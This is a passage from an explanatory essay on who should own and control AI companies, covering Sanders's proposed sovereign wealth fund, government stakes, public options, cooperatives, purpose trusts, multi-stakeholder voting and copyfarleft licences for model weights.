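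The ruling might not cover the AI commission. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court, whereas the commission would only manage shares. The Court also left open whether its ruling applies to bodies without executive power, and mentioned the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, as a possible exception. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court ruled the same day that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before dismissing her. But a commission inside the Treasury that uses government property to pursue government policy looks much more like part of the executive than a central bank does.

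Either outcome weakens the claim that the public would be in control. If the protection survived, voters who disliked the commission's decisions could not remove its members for up to five years, even by electing a new president. If the courts struck it down, the president could dismiss commissioners who voted the wrong way and keep the loyal ones. That would arguably be more democratic, since voters can remove a president, but it would also give one person great influence over half the votes in companies that now compete with each other. This is close to what Forethought hoped to avoid by sharing an AI project among several countries.

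### The $1,000 payment

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. That payout would total $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people, but only if all of it went on direct payments. The bill also lists health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the money, and spending on those would reduce the direct payments. Congress would still have to vote for the payout, because the bill only authorises it to spend the 5%.

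The fund would own shares, but it would also need cash. Companies pay dividends on every share, whether the fund or a private investor owns it, so they would have to distribute $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Many AI companies pay no dividend because they spend all their earnings on growth. A commentator interviewed for Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* expected no normal dividends "for a very long time".

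The fund could instead sell shares to pay for distributions, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. Selling 5% of the holding to private investors would cut the government's stake in each company from 50% to 47.5% in the first year, and the government would no longer have enough votes to be sure of blocking any proposal.

The size of the cheques would vary too. Alaska's oil fund paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in the bill. Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value halved, the payout would too, and households that had come to rely on it would lose income.

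### Conflicting duties and shared owners

Most objections concern what would happen in the boardroom. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank in Washington, points out that the government's directors could knowingly harm a company's finances without answering to its other owners. It also predicts that the remaining directors would change their votes for fear of retaliation, and that suppliers would worry more about their relationship with the White House than about making the best product.

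Supporters of the bill can reply that this freedom is deliberate. A director who had to put shareholders' returns first could not delay a profitable model on safety grounds, and the public would want its votes partly to make such delays possible. Some AI companies are already public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a social purpose against profit. The solvency requirement would also stop the government's directors from ruining a company, but they could still make it much less profitable, and pension savers who own shares would bear part of the loss.

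The Forum's other main objection is that the government would own half of every competitor. Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and takes customers from Anthropic, raising its profits by $1 billion and lowering Anthropic's by the same amount. OpenAI's private owners benefit, but the government gains $500 million on one holding and loses $500 million on the other, so as an investor it has no reason to want the price cut. The Forum compares this to interlocking directorates, where one person sits on the boards of two competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition law, prohibits such arrangements.

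The comparison is imperfect. The commission could appoint different people to each board, and large investment funds already legally own shares in competing companies. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when all the directors have the same goals. Its doubt is reasonable, because the directors could act alike without speaking to each other.

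The ban on coordination is also a problem for people who support the bill on safety grounds. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down. Because the companies are racing each other, an effective delay would have to apply to all of them at once. But if the commission used the government's half ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic to vote for the same six-month pause at both, it would be coordinating their competitive conduct, which the bill seems to prohibit.

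Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have a reason to make sure the companies never failed. The bill forbids the fund to rescue them but would not stop Congress from paying for a rescue with other money. Congress would face more pressure to do so if a collapse also cut everyone's annual payment. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in general, arguing that critics overlook the "civic dividends". Under this bill, those dividends would depend on a commission that voters could influence only very indirectly.

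### Stakes by agreement

The Trump administration has shown interest in much smaller holdings. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 5 June that Trump had said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The remarks surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, but not OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly first raised the idea with the administration in 2025.

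The US government already owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, including 10% of Intel, which made it Intel's largest shareholder. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes Trump's motive as profit rather than populism, and says the government often got its shares in return for federal money first offered without that condition. The government has less to offer a company that is not waiting for a grant. Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) found no legal mechanism for giving the public a stake in OpenAI.

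In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* values the stake at more than $40 billion, based on a company valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 for each American, and a 5% annual payout would give each person about $6 a year. A 5% stake also could not block a decision on its own.

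OpenAI wanted other large developers to give up shares as well, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The offer became public days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observes that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the company's releases.

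The talks were then at a very early stage, and Semafor's reporter thought a government stake would probably never happen. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced an agreement.

### A public competitor

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them, but they prefer a different approach while the companies are thriving. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims and don't reject public shareholdings outright. They object that an owner wants its property to gain value, so a government that owned half of the AI industry would be tempted to relax regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, hold back competitors and encourage people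 to use AI where it does no good.

They give the example of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, worth about $5 trillion. If Nvidia's value doubled, so would the value of the fund's stake, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Half of Nvidia would be worth $2.5 trillion, more than a third of the $7 trillion estimate. A fund meant to restrain AI developers would therefore depend heavily on a company that profits when developers buy more chips.

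Nathan Sanders and Schneier also cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund has large investments in oil companies. The investments do not seem to have made the companies greener, and Sanders and Schneier argue that dependence on oil money has held the Norwegian government back from acting on climate change. American public pension funds have also struggled to steer the companies they invest in, because their legal duty to earn a return comes first.

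Neither example closely matches the bill. Norway's fund usually owns only a small percentage of each company, so its record is little guide to how an owner with half the votes would act. The bill, published ten days after the essay, would free the government's directors from the duty that constrains the pension funds, but politicians would still answer to voters who received a yearly cheque and wanted a bigger one. The senator's critics disagree about how much the government would care about profit. The American Action Forum expects it to care too little, while Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect it to care too much.

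Their own plan treats money and influence separately, and would share the wealth through taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use, and others have suggested taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. A tax brings in cash from the start and doesn't depend on dividends or share prices. A government that taxed data centres' electricity would still have a conflict of interest, since it would earn more when they used more. But the annual electricity bill is much smaller than the industry's market value, so the conflict should be smaller.

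To gain influence, they propose a public option, in which federal or state governments would pay public institutions to build and run the models. Private companies would have to offer something at least as good to keep their customers. If the public service kept no record of people's conversations, for instance, a company that sold such records would have to give people another reason to choose it. The idea comes from American health policy, where supporters of a public option want a government insurance plan to compete with private insurers. Switzerland has already built a public model, Apertus, though it is well behind the leading private ones.

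They distinguish this from "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. Technology companies often use that phrase to sell their products to governments, which can end up paying for a system they don't control.

A public option avoids several of the bill's problems. Nobody has to value a company, split it in two or decide how a government director should vote. If several states built their own models, no president could control all of them by dismissing a few officials. However, taxpayers would have to pay for the service and keep paying as private models improved, because a service that fell too far behind would put little pressure on private companies.

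Competition also works only through people who can choose which model to use. A customer who distrusts a private chatbot can switch to the public one, but a job applicant cannot choose the model an employer uses to screen applications, and the victim of a cyberattack cannot choose the model used to plan it. A good public model also would not stop a private laboratory from training a dangerous one. Nathan Sanders and Schneier intend the public option to complement direct regulation of private companies, and regulation would have to deal with these cases.

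## The case for ownership by workers and affected communities

The proposals so far would all give the public influence through the state. Some socialists and supporters of cooperatives object that officials would simply replace executives, leaving the people affected with little more say than before. Meyerson (2026) recalls that Michael Harrington, who founded the Democratic Socialists of America, used to say that "any idiot can nationalize a company". Harrington thought the harder question was whether anyone could "socialize" it, which roughly means putting it under the control of the people who work in it or depend on it.

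### Dahl's argument for democracy at work

The best-known philosophical case for workers' control comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), he argued that the reasons for democracy in the state are also reasons for democracy in the firm. He began with any association whose members need to make decisions that bind them all. His main premises were roughly these:

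- The people who have to obey the decisions should be the ones who make them.
- Each member's interests deserve equal weight.
- Adults are generally the best judges of their own interests.
- No group of members is so much better qualified than the rest that it should rule them.

Most people accept these premises for a town or a country, and together they support giving each member an equal vote. Dahl thought they also apply to a firm. Managers make binding rules about hours, pay and tasks, and they can dismiss anyone who disobeys. Shareholders, who don't have to follow these rules, choose the board that appoints the managers, while the employees who do have to follow them usually have no vote. A defender of this arrangement must either reject a premise, which would also weaken the case for elections, or show that firms differ from states.

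The usual objection to workplace democracy is that workers join a firm by choice and can leave, whereas a state claims authority over everyone born in its territory. Dahl replied that leaving a job can be as hard as leaving a town, and that nobody would take away residents' votes just because they could move elsewhere. His reply shows that people can have both a right to leave and a right to vote, but it doesn't quite show that every firm must be democratic, since some workers might knowingly give up a vote for higher pay.

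The objection is also stronger for some workers than for others. Furendal notes that companies compete for scarce AI engineers, so a senior researcher who dislikes a laboratory's decisions can probably find another well-paid job. Leaving is harder for the content moderators in Nairobi and Manila whose work Trebor Scholz and Mark Esposito describe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They spend hours a day looking at violence and abuse so that AI systems can learn to recognise it. But many of them work for subcontractors, so they would have no vote if a laboratory became a cooperative of its direct employees.

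People outside the industry can't resign. A translator whose clients switch to AI, for example, has no contract with the laboratory to cancel. In an earlier book, *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl discussed the broader principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in them. Applied to an AI laboratory, that principle would make the staff a tiny minority of the voters.

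### The dispute over nationalisation

The American socialist magazine Jacobin published a series of articles on these questions after Bernie Sanders announced his plan for the public to own half of the large AI companies. The contributors agreed that billionaires should not control AI but disagreed about who should.

Some wanted more nationalisation. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that executives who expect their products to destroy so many livelihoods can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair to them. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposed nationalisation. It called AI a weapon of class war, which managers value because it turns skilled jobs into unskilled ones, and argued that a new owner would not change what the technology was designed to do.

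That second argument is too sweeping, because an owner can choose to develop tools that help skilled workers. But it adds to the worry that an annual payment from Sanders's fund would make voters want higher AI profits, since some of those profits would come from helping employers cut wages.

Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* argued that the left had concentrated on who owns the shares and neglected who makes the decisions. It proposed starting with whom AI affects and how deeply, rather than leaving those decisions to executives, shareholders, engineers or even elected officials. It suggested that workers facing automation may be the largest group with a stake.

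The same article reports that Cecilia Rikap, like Furendal, distinguishes owning a company from controlling it. She calls American nationalisation a "nationalist trap", because data from the rest of the world helped to train the models. She wants "international, democratic control" through new public institutions. MacAskill's international project would hardly satisfy her, since the United States would own 52% of it. An American worker cooperative would not either, because its members would be no more answerable to people in Kenya or Brazil than the American government is.

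Some supporters of cooperatives doubt that the state could take control even if voters wanted it to. *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (Tortorici and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of the International Criminal Court, whose chief prosecutor lost access to an official email account. By the paper's account, Microsoft blocked it after American sanctions. Three American companies own about two thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure, and many public agencies depend on private contractors. Tortorici and Scholz conclude that workers need economic power of their own before they can reclaim the state, and that cooperatives allied with unions could provide it. They admit that many cooperatives have hollowed out their democratic structures, and that some serve conservative ruling parties.

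A government might also stop being democratic once it had the technology. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) distinguishes democratising AI from putting a democratic government in charge of it. If superintelligence arrived, people would keep their civil liberties only if whoever controlled it allowed them to. An elected government with that much power would no longer need voters' consent. Dickens considers spreading the power more widely, but warns that putting powerful AI systems in more hands would increase the risk of catastrophe through competition. He would rather pause frontier development altogether.

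### How a purpose trust would work

In *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (Jacobin, 2026), Peter Dorman proposes putting AI companies under purpose trusts instead of public ownership. He accepts that public ownership would share the wealth and could give regulators information that companies now keep to themselves. But he argues that people vote only occasionally, and that their influence weakens as decisions pass down through a bureaucracy. People also want different things from AI, and purpose trusts could pursue different public purposes side by side.

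In an ordinary trust, one person manages property for another. If a woman leaves shares to a bank to manage for her nephew, the bank is the trustee and the nephew is the beneficiary, who can sue if the bank misuses the shares. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of a beneficiary. To put an AI company into one, the owners would transfer its voting shares to trustees, who would elect the company's directors and would have to use their votes to serve the purpose written in the trust's founding document.

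The trust does not have to receive the profits. When the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family gave up ownership in 2022, a purpose trust received all the voting shares, which were 2% of the total. The other 98% carried no votes and went to an organisation that spends the dividends on environmental causes.

Enforcement is harder because a purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue the trustees. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that trust law traditionally required a beneficiary so that someone with a legal claim would watch the trustees. A purpose trust needs someone else in that role. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, the founding document can name a person to enforce the trust, and a court can appoint someone if it doesn't. The model law also limits such trusts to 21 years, so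 founders who want a permanent one choose a state that has removed the limit, such as Delaware or Oregon.

The founders therefore choose the purpose, the first trustees and usually the enforcer. A member of the public who thinks the trustees have betrayed "the benefit of humanity" normally has no right to sue. A purpose trust can stop owners from selling the company for personal gain, but it is democratic only if its rules make it so, for instance by letting workers and users elect the trustees and by naming a union or consumer group as enforcer.

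Anthropic already has a partial version. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees may ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense, so the trustees depend partly on the company to tell them what it is doing.

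Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with how the companies behave. Lévesque concludes that structures meant to balance a social mission against commerce cannot withstand financial pressure, and that the companies' plans to sell shares to the public make that pressure worse. This evidence comes from companies that still need to please investors. A trust with all the votes would be in a stronger position, but it would have trouble raising money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of recommendations for frontier laboratories, points out that companies owned by such trusts usually need to earn more than they spend before they can borrow or sell equity. Most frontier laboratories spend more than they earn. Trust ownership may also scare off investors in a new company, and the existing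 owners of an established company may block it.

### The solidarity stack

Purpose trusts would change who controls existing companies. The platform-cooperative movement prefers to create new organisations, building worker-owned and user-owned alternatives to commercial apps. Scholz and Esposito call their version for AI the "solidarity stack", after the computing term for a set of technologies in which each layer depends on the one below. They want cooperatives, communities and public institutions to own every layer, from minerals to applications, because a cooperative that rents its computing still depends on the company it rents from.

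Some of the layers already exist on a small scale. The table combines their examples with Transkribus, a handwriting-recognition service that Scholz and Tortorici's *Cooperative AI?* lists among existing cooperative projects.

| Layer | Existing examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and chips | None named | A cooperative mine or chipmaker |
| Data centres and networks | Hostsharing in Germany, Som Connexió in Spain | Anything close to the capacity of the big cloud companies |
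| Data | MIDATA, a Swiss platform for members' health records | The enormous general collections used to train advanced models |
| Labour | Gamayyar, a Kenyan cooperative of moderators, data labellers and engineers | Membership for most of the industry's data workers |
| Models | Apertus, from two Swiss public universities | A cooperative model at the frontier |
| Applications | Transkribus; Animorph's tools for dementia care | A general-purpose rival to ChatGPT |

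The proposals have the largest gaps at the hardware level, where equipment costs the most. Scholz and Esposito want transparent supply chains and community ownership of mineral resources, but they don't explain how a cooperative would make a chip. isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026) has a chapter on "open silicon", but a chip with a design anyone can use would still have to be made in a factory.

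Advocates cite rural electricity in America as a precedent. In the 1930s communities formed cooperatives, with federal support, to build their own power systems, and such cooperatives now serve about 42 million people. This is encouraging for a cooperative that wants to buy chips and run a data centre, but less so for one that wants to make chips, since the electricity cooperatives could buy their generators and cables from ordinary manufacturers. AI chips also become outdated much faster than power lines, which stay useful for decades.

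The electricity cooperatives belong to their customers, not their workers. MIDATA belongs to the people whose health data it holds, and Apertus comes from public universities. A rule that admitted only governments and worker cooperatives would therefore exclude some of the movement's best examples.

Scholz and Esposito write that 1.2 million workers in 53 countries are already building the "solidarity stack". Their examples include couriers and web agencies as well as AI projects, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people could train an advanced model. They would connect the small projects through common technical standards and federated learning, in which each organisation trains a model on its own computers and shares the changes to the model instead of the data. Scholz and Tortorici accept that AI is too expensive for most cooperatives. They think the most plausible path is hybrid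 ownership, with public institutions, cooperatives and grassroots movements sharing control.

In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, Evgeny Morozov also argues for many small projects. He thinks people can't settle their values in advance because using AI changes what they value, so he criticises plans in which a democratic assembly sets goals and engineers then build AI to meet them. Nobody voted on whether talking to chatbots should become part of everyday life, or worked out beforehand how it would affect teaching and friendship. Morozov would fund city governments, cooperatives and social movements to try different kinds of AI, live with them and abandon the ones they dislike. For example, a city might run a model trained on local documents under rules set by residents.

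Local experimentation makes sense for an AI school tutor or a housing office's chatbot, where failure does limited damage. It is much less attractive for a model that could help someone design a weapon, because a city could not undo the release of the model's weights.

### When staff decide for everyone else

Suppose that 3,000 people own an AI laboratory, each with one vote, and are deciding whether to release a model that would make them all rich and put several million people out of work. The vote could be fair among the owners, but the people who would lose their jobs would have no say in it.

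The Collective Intelligence Project likes the idea of giving AI workers more power, but warns that they may lack the information to decide well and cannot be relied on to serve the public, particularly when a few highly paid employees have a lot of money at stake. Some workers may not even have a vote. Scholz and Tortorici report that most of the workforce at Mondragon, the large Spanish network of cooperatives, are not members. Automation could further reduce the number of voters. If AI took over most of the research and a laboratory needed only 300 people instead of 3,000, each would have ten times as much voting power.

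Furendal thinks the case for collective ownership is strongest where private AI companies could become powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions. The same worry would apply to a cooperative that controlled the world's most powerful AI system. An elected government answers to people outside the laboratory, but only to its own citizens, so Rikap's objection still applies.

One way to include outsiders is to give them shares. RadicalxChange (2026) describes a proposal to treat a trained model as a kind of company in which the people who supplied the data hold equity in proportion to their contributions. This would reward prolific writers and programmers, but a warehouse worker who had published nothing online could lose a job to AI and hold no equity in the model. Furendal adds that most individuals' data is worth almost nothing until someone combines it with everyone else's, so the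 typical holding would be tiny.

Other remedies give outsiders a say without depending on their data. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a council of experts and members of the public, with a seat on the company's board. It compares this to codetermination in Germany, where workers elect some of the directors. In the largest German companies, workers elect half the supervisory board, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. A single public representative on a nine-member board would see the board's papers and could argue against a release, but the other eight members could ignore the argument.

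The council could also be a citizens' assembly. Organisers randomly select a group that resembles the population in age, sex and region. Its members hear evidence, question experts and are asked to reach a decision together. Belgium's German-speaking region has a permanent body of this kind. Assembly members don't need to win an election, and people who have never used the product are as likely to be chosen as its keenest customers. However, the public can't vote members out, and whoever picks the experts and writes the questions has a lot of influence over the result.

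AI companies have shown interest in public deliberation, perhaps because it can seem free of conflict. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, engineers tend to prefer efficient ways of adding up opinions people already hold, but they and supporters of deliberation both hope to find the best answer. *There's a model for democratizing AI* criticizes OpenAI's experiments as "democracy, only without the politics", because the results were not binding and covered only issues the company would rather not decide itself. A company could give an assembly real power through a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions, but few executives are likely to offer one voluntarily.

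A multi-stakeholder cooperative extends membership beyond workers to groups such as users, local residents and public bodies. Italy has about 14,000 social and multi-stakeholder cooperatives, according to Scholz and Tortorici. If all members voted together, the largest group could outvote the others, so some cooperatives give each group a fixed share of the votes. French law allows this in collective-interest cooperatives, provided each group has between 10% and 50% of the votes.

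Suppose the laboratory with 3,000 workers also admits three million users and 150 citizens chosen by lot as members. 80% of the workers, 45% of the users and 40% of the citizens vote to release a new model.

| Voting rule | Vote in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only workers vote | 80% | Release |
| Everyone votes together | 45% | No release |
| Each group has a third of the votes | 55% | Release |
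| Every group must have a majority | 80%, 45% and 40% | No release |

The result changes from row to row even though everyone's opinions stay the same. If everyone votes together, the workers hold only 0.1% of the votes and have almost no influence. If each group has a third of the votes, one worker's vote counts as much as those of 1,000 users, which is far from the equality Dahl had in mind. The workers can also win with only minority support in the other two groups.

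Requiring a majority in every group protects outsiders best when the groups are deciding whether to release a model. The same rule would be dangerous for withdrawing one, because the workers alone could block the withdrawal and keep a harmful product on sale. It would be safer to require every group to approve a release but let any one of them suspend it. But a small group could then hold up a useful model for months to extract concessions.

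*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vote on the finished model comes too late. Its proposal would also let affected groups, including the general public, influence earlier decisions, such as whether to build a system, what data to use and what goals to train it towards. A group's votes could count for more at one stage than at another. For instance, patients might have more influence over the use of medical records, and engineers over the model's design. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process to set these weights, perhaps a citizens' council with expert advisers.

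But someone has to appoint the first council. If the founders do it, they can choose people who agree with them, and if the workers do it, outsiders again depend on the workers' goodwill. A legislature could set minimum shares for each group, as France's has done. The public's power over an independent cooperative would then depend on a law passed by politicians, whom supporters of workers' ownership hoped to rely on less.

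## Licences that admit cooperatives and exclude companies

A worker-owned laboratory could try to keep its models away from ordinary companies by using a copyright licence. It could publish a model online on terms that let other cooperatives, but not companies such as Google, sell services based on it. This would cost very little, need no new legislation or regulator, and reach most of the world, because nearly every country recognises foreign copyrights. But the approach depends on the law recognising copyright in the model, which is far from certain.

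### From copyleft to copyfarleft

The MIT licence, one of the most common software licences, lets people do almost anything with a program as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company can build the program into a closed product without sharing any source code. The computer scientist Richard Stallman and the lawyer Eben Moglen wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) to prevent this, as Dulong de Rosnay recounts in *Open Licensing Peer Production* (2021). Anyone may use, change or sell a GPL program, but whoever distributes a version must supply its source code on the same terms, a condition known as copyleft.

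The GPL requires a company to offer source code only to those who receive a copy of the program, so a company that runs a changed program on its own servers doesn't have to offer the code to its customers. The Affero version of the licence (AGPL) requires the company to offer those customers the source code too (Open Source Initiative, *GNU Affero General Public License version 3*).

Copyleft licences such as the GPL set the same conditions on the use of code for everyone. A company with 100,000 employees may use a GPL program on the same terms as a cooperative of five, and will usually earn more from it because it has more money to invest. Dmytri Kleiner, who wrote *The Telekommunist Manifesto*, argued in 2007 that copyleft alone would therefore never change who owns productive assets. He proposed "copyfarleft" licences, which would let workers earn money by applying their own labour to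 shared property but would bar owners from earning money by hiring others to work with it.

### Three copyfarleft licences, clause by clause

The first of these licences was Magyar and Kleiner's *Peer Production License*, adapted from a Creative Commons licence that bans commercial use. Section 3 gives everyone free permission to copy, adapt and distribute a work. Section 4(b) prohibits uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage, but 4(c) allows them for worker-owned businesses that distribute all their profits and other financial gains among the worker-owners. Section 4(d) bars any use, even an internal experiment, by a privately owned business that seeks profit from the labour of paid employees.

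Read literally, the rule on profits would disqualify a cooperative that builds AI if it kept part of its surplus to buy chips. Customer-owned cooperatives, like those that supply electricity in rural America, could not use the work commercially either.

The licence requires less sharing than its origins suggest. Section 4(a) requires copies of the original work to stay under the same terms. Dulong de Rosnay classes the licence as share-alike, which normally means that adapted versions must carry the same terms too, but the text does not expressly require this. An excluded company would still have no permission to use the parts of the original that an adapted version contained.

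Wind River's copy of the *Anti-Capitalist Software License (v 1.4)* fits on a single page. (Wind River is a software company that hosts the text.) The licence lets people copy, change and sell a program on four conditions:

1. They keep the copyright notice and the licence.
2. The user is an individual working for themselves, a non-profit, an educational institution, or an organisation that shares profit among all its members and lets non-members set the price of their labour.
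3. If the user is an organisation with owners, all the owners are workers and all the workers are owners, with equal shares or equal votes.
4. If the user is an organisation, it is not a police force or an army, and does not work for one.

The third condition is stricter than the cooperative movement's standard, under which most workers should be members. A cooperative with 80 members and 20 newly hired employees would meet that standard but not qualify for the licence. The fourth condition seems to exclude a cooperative that does a single job for the police, even if it uses the software for something else. The licence doesn't require users to publish their changes. According to the Anti-Capitalist Software License FAQ, publishing code can drain a small group's resources and expose sensitive information, and the way people organise their work matters more than whether others can read the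 resulting code.

CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle-delivery cooperatives founded in France in 2017, wrote its Coopyleft licence for the software its members use to run deliveries. It had more than 67 member cooperatives when Papadimitropoulos and Malamidis studied it in *The Transformative Potential of Platform Cooperativism*. CoopCycle began with the Peer Production License, but a participant in the forum thread *Coop Software License* explained that this was a poor fit for software. CoopCycle therefore took the AGPL, which requires changes to be shared, and added a section on commercial use.

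Under CoopCycle's licence, an organisation that uses the software commercially must be a cooperative that employs its riders, directly or through an umbrella company, and must meet the European Union's definition of the social economy, according to CoopCycle's *Un bien commun*. According to the summary in CoopCycle's *Coopyleft*, associations also qualify, and companies in transition have up to four years to become cooperatives. Anyone may read the code and install it for non-commercial purposes. CoopCycle took its definition of commercial use from an agreement between Creative Commons and SACEM, which collects music royalties in France, as it explains in *Valorising digital commons through an IP license* (2024).

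An AI laboratory has no riders, so it would have to rewrite the employment clause. For example, it could require users to employ their data labellers, which would help the subcontracted workers whom a cooperative of engineers might otherwise leave out.

### How they compare with other licences

Developers of AI models have written restrictive licences of their own. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) admit any user but ban particular uses. One forbids using a model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, as Henderson and Lemley note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models comes with an acceptable use policy and also restricts some users. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that a company needs separate permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, and that people and companies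 based in the European Union get no rights over models that handle images as well as text, although they may use products built on them.

| Licence | Who may use the work | Limits on purpose | What users must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Anyone | None | Nothing, but they must keep the notice |
| GPL | Anyone | None | Source code of versions they distribute |
| AGPL | Anyone | None | The same, plus source code of changed versions they run for others over a network |
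| RAIL | Anyone | A list of banned uses | Usually no code, but they must pass on the bans |
| Llama 4 | Most people and companies, but not the very largest without permission | Acceptable-use policy | No code, but they must pass on the licence and display the Llama name |
| Peer Production | Worker-owned businesses; others only non-commercially; private employers not at all | Commercial use only for worker-owned businesses | Copies of the original stay under the licence |
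| Anti-Capitalist | Self-employed people, non-profits, educational institutions and equal worker-owners | None, but no police or military users | Nothing, but they must keep the notice |
| Coopyleft | Cooperatives and associations; others only non-commercially | Commercial use only for those groups | As under the AGPL |

Only the first three are open-source licences. The Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative uses to approve such licences, forbids discrimination against any person or group, and against any field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The GPL passes because it gives a bank, an army and a cooperative the same permission in return for the same duties. A RAIL licence breaks the rule on fields by banning certain uses. Copyfarleft licences also break the rule on persons, because they are designed to treat cooperatives and companies differently.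 Fixing this would mean removing the restriction that makes them copyfarleft.

CoopCycle describes its priority as political and says openly that Coopyleft is not open source. ScanCode LicenseDB classifies a related licence, the *Cooperative Non-Violent Public License v7*, as "Proprietary Free", meaning that the software costs nothing but remains under its owner's control.

Losing open-source status also makes it harder to use existing free software. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a combined program to release all of it under GPL terms, with no extra restrictions. A cooperative that merged GPL code with code under the Peer Production License could not obey both licences, so it could not legally distribute the result. It would have to do without a very large stock of free software that companies can use.

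### One model, four users

Suppose a developer releases a translation model, and assume for now that a copyright licence can govern it. A software company with outside shareholders and a worker cooperative both want to use it to sell translations. A health ministry wants to translate leaflets to give away, and an army wants to translate captured documents.

| Licence | Software company | Worker cooperative | Health ministry | Army |
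|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPL or AGPL | Yes, sharing source code where required | Same | Same | Same |
| RAIL | Yes, unless the licence bans the use | Same | Same | Same |
| Llama 4 | Yes, unless it is too large, within the use policy | Yes, within the use policy | Same | Same |
| Peer Production | No | Yes, if it pays out all its surplus to worker-owners | Yes, it seems | Yes, it seems |
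| Anti-Capitalist | No | Yes, if every worker is an equal owner | Unclear | No |
| Coopyleft | Not commercially | Yes, if it meets the employment and social-economy tests | Apparently, if the use is non-commercial | Apparently, if the use is non-commercial |

The Peer Production License gives the oddest result, because it forbids a two-person company with one paid employee any use of the model but apparently allows an army to use it. An army is not a privately owned business, and it doesn't translate captured documents for commercial advantage. The Anti-Capitalist licence excludes the army, but it is unclear whether it excludes the ministry. A ministry makes no profit, so it might count as a "non-profit organization", although lawyers more often use that term for charities and associations. A state university would qualify as an educational institution unless its work for the army disqualified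 it.

None of the three licences lists governments as permitted users. A state-owned company that charged for its AI service would probably not qualify under any of them, because the state, not its workers, owns it. So none of them matches a rule that reserves advanced AI for governments and worker cooperatives. A lawyer could add governments to the list of users, but the term would include armies, police forces and dictatorships unless the licence defined it more narrowly.

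Governments that publish their own software often prefer to let everyone use it. For instance, the European Commission must normally release its open-source software under the European Union Public Licence (Interoperable Europe, 2024). That licence is open source, so companies may use the software.

### Is there copyright in model weights?

The example depends entirely on the law treating the model like an ordinary program. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that American law does so, for two reasons.

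American copyright protects only what a human has created. People choose a model's training data and design, but software sets the weights automatically. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court ruled in 2023 that a picture could not be copyrighted when the applicant named a machine as its only author. An appeals court agreed in 2025. A developer could try to distinguish that case by pointing to the human decisions that go into training.

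Copyright does not protect a method or procedure, however much effort went into it. Weights are instructions for turning an input into an output, so a court could treat them as purely functional. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes copyright in weights as unlikely, but notes the lack of settled precedent.

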